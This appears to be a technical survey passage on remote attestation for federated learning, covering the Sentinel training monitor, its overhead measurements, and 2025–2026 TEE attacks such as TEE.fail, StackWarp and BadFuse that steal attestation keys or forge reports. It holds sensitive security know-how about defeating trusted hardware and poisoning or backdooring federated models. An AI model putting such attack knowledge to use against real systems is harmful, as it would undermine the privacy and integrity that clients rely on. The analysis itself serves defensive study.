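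*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions DeepAttest, a scheme that puts a device-specific fingerprint in the model's weights. The device's TEE checks for this fingerprint to verify that the model is legitimate. The paper also describes an earlier way to check training, in which the TEE repeats part of the work and reports any difference.

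### Sentinel: checking the training itself

Zhang and colleagues' own system, Sentinel, monitors the whole of local training. The *task owner*, who runs the federation, adds monitoring instructions to the training code. A recorder in the device's TEE then logs two kinds of information:

- *Control flow* is the order in which the program runs its instructions, including every jump, function call and return. An attacker who redirects the program to a malicious optimiser changes this order.
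- *Critical variables* include settings such as the learning rate and the loaded dataset, which must not change during training. They also include the weights, gradients and loss, which may change only through the proper steps. For example, only the optimiser may change the weights.

The server sends a new challenge with the model in each round. At the end, the TEE signs

H(CF, CV, δ, ch)

where H is a hash function, CF and CV are the two logs, δ is the client update and ch is the challenge. The challenge stops a client from replaying a valid report from an earlier round. The server aggregates the update only if the signature is valid and both logs match what honest training would produce.

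Earlier attestation schemes for other devices often compress the control flow into a chain of hashes. Sentinel instead records the full path, which is practical because training repeats the same few steps. The server can then stop checking at the first mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with 64 to 256 training examples and one pass over the data:

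| Model and data | Extra running time | Extra memory | Size of logs | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small, clothing images | 16.8–19.1% | 0.7–0.9% | 29–119 KB | 2.7–6.3 ms |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-10 | 17.4–20.0% | 0.3–0.4% | 29–119 KB | 2.7–6.2 ms |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 12.5–17.6% | 0.2–0.3% | 3–16 KB | 2.0–2.7 ms |
| Text network, film reviews | 8.7–9.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 2–10 KB | 1.9–2.1 ms |

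These overheads seem acceptable for small datasets, but the logs grow with the number of examples. At the rate for MobileNet, five passes over 2,000 images would produce about 4.6 megabytes of logs per round.

The detection tests simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds, using one server and three Raspberry Pis. Some malicious clients redirected the program, and others replaced the finished update. In the eight tests with a backdoor, the trigger never worked under Sentinel. It worked in 8% to 71% of cases with plain averaging, and in 98% to 100% with Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours.

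Zhang and colleagues also claim the highest accuracy against attacks that only damage the model, but their results support this in just five of eight tests. In two of the other three, Krum scores 84% and 88.5% on CIFAR-10. No other CIFAR-10 result in the paper exceeds 69%, so these two are probably errors.

The perfect result against backdoors is limited because both attacks do exactly what the recorder is built to detect. A client could instead put mislabelled images in its dataset before training starts. The program would then run correctly on bad data, and the logs would contain nothing unusual. Sentinel also relies on the added monitoring code and the privileged software that enforces it, so an attacker who controls those could escape detection.

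The scheme offers the client no protection from the server, because it treats the task owner, who writes the training code, as trusted. A malicious model would still produce a valid report. In the scheme as described, the server also needs each individual update to check the signature, which conflicts with secure aggregation. Clients could sign the masked update instead, but the logs might still reveal something about their data.

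### Stolen keys and forged reports

All of these checks fail if an attacker can sign reports with a genuine attestation key. The attacker could then run any program on an ordinary computer and claim that it is the approved one. In Papaya, a fake TEE would reveal each phone's mask, which the attacker could use to recover that phone's update. In Google's newest system, a fake key service would receive the training examples themselves, so a broken TEE does more harm when training moves to the server.

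Three attacks in 2025 used an *interposer*, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM target DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three work because the processor encrypts the same data to the same ciphertext each time, which lets someone watching the memory traffic recognise repeated values.

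The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail requires physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. With this attack, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted attestation keys even from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also used stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also published an advisory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Eichner and colleagues had already excluded physical attacks, partly because they considered them highly sophisticated, but that reason is much weaker now that the equipment is cheap.

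Several attacks from 2026 need no physical access. They assume that the attacker controls the server's software, a situation these TEEs are supposed to withstand.

| Attack | Access needed | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, DDR5 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Stolen keys, including attestation keys |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX on servers | Broken SGX protection |
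| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Broken memory protection |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host's software | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Interference with protected programs |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | AMD EPYC | Access to protected memory; forged reports |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | Code running on the chip's security processor | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version |

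StackWarp affects what a protected program does, so a valid report no longer means that the program ran correctly. CISPA, the German research centre that found the flaw, states in *StackWarp* (2026) that the attack doesn't need to read the program's memory. SecurityWeek considers real attacks unlikely and reports that AMD published an advisory. Fabricked is more serious for attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that ETH Zurich researchers achieved a 100% success rate with it.

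BadFuse is the hardest to repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker who can run code on outdated firmware extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys, and can then forge a report for firmware that the machine doesn't have. AMD patched the initial flaw, but a patch can't replace a stolen seed because the seed is in the silicon. Clients could reject the whole Milan family, since it has its own certificate, but this would also exclude honest servers.

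More attacks followed in August and September. To use Mior or Skyfall, an attacker must control the *hypervisor*, the software that manages a server's virtual machines. Mior also requires control of the BIOS. According to The Hacker News, AMD listed fixes dated 12 August, with platform firmware for server makers to follow in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The same outlet reported on 14 September that DDRop breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Fixes help clients only if the clients also raise the minimum firmware version they accept. Otherwise, an attacker can keep using an unpatched server.

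As a partial remedy, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes verifying that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. This would make it harder to use a stolen key on a computer at home, but it gives little protection if the data centre's operator is the attacker.

### How far attestation reduces the need for trust

Eichner and colleagues argue that their system spreads trust between the hardware maker and everyone who runs the platform. To break the privacy guarantee without public evidence, an attacker needs both a hardware failure and someone inside the platform who exploits it. This is a good argument when the attacker is an intruder or a single dishonest employee, but a weaker one when the operator itself is malicious, because the operator is already inside the platform and has physical access to the machines. Eichner and colleagues suggest adding secure multi-party computation,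 which would split the secrets between several parties, but leave this to future work.

Clients also depend on people to review the code. The firmware may be small, but Google's faster configuration includes a complete Linux system, and the training program relies on large machine learning libraries. Phones could require approval from an independent auditor as well as from Google, but the production system did not use this option as of the March 2025 revision of Eichner and colleagues' paper. As with signed models, a public log may expose a malicious program only after phones have used it.

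Older devices are a problem mainly when the device has to attest. A phone needs only software to check a server's report, so Google's approach can include phones without a suitable TEE. A federation that requires reports from its clients would lose those phones, whose data may differ from the data on other phones. Huba and colleagues saw a similar effect when Papaya discarded updates from slow phones, which often held the most examples. For the users with the most data, the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47.8 to 73.2.

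Attestation identifies the program that ran but does not assess the model it produced, even if the hardware is perfect and the code is well reviewed. A valid report, like a proof of aggregation, can accompany a model that contains a backdoor or poisoned updates.
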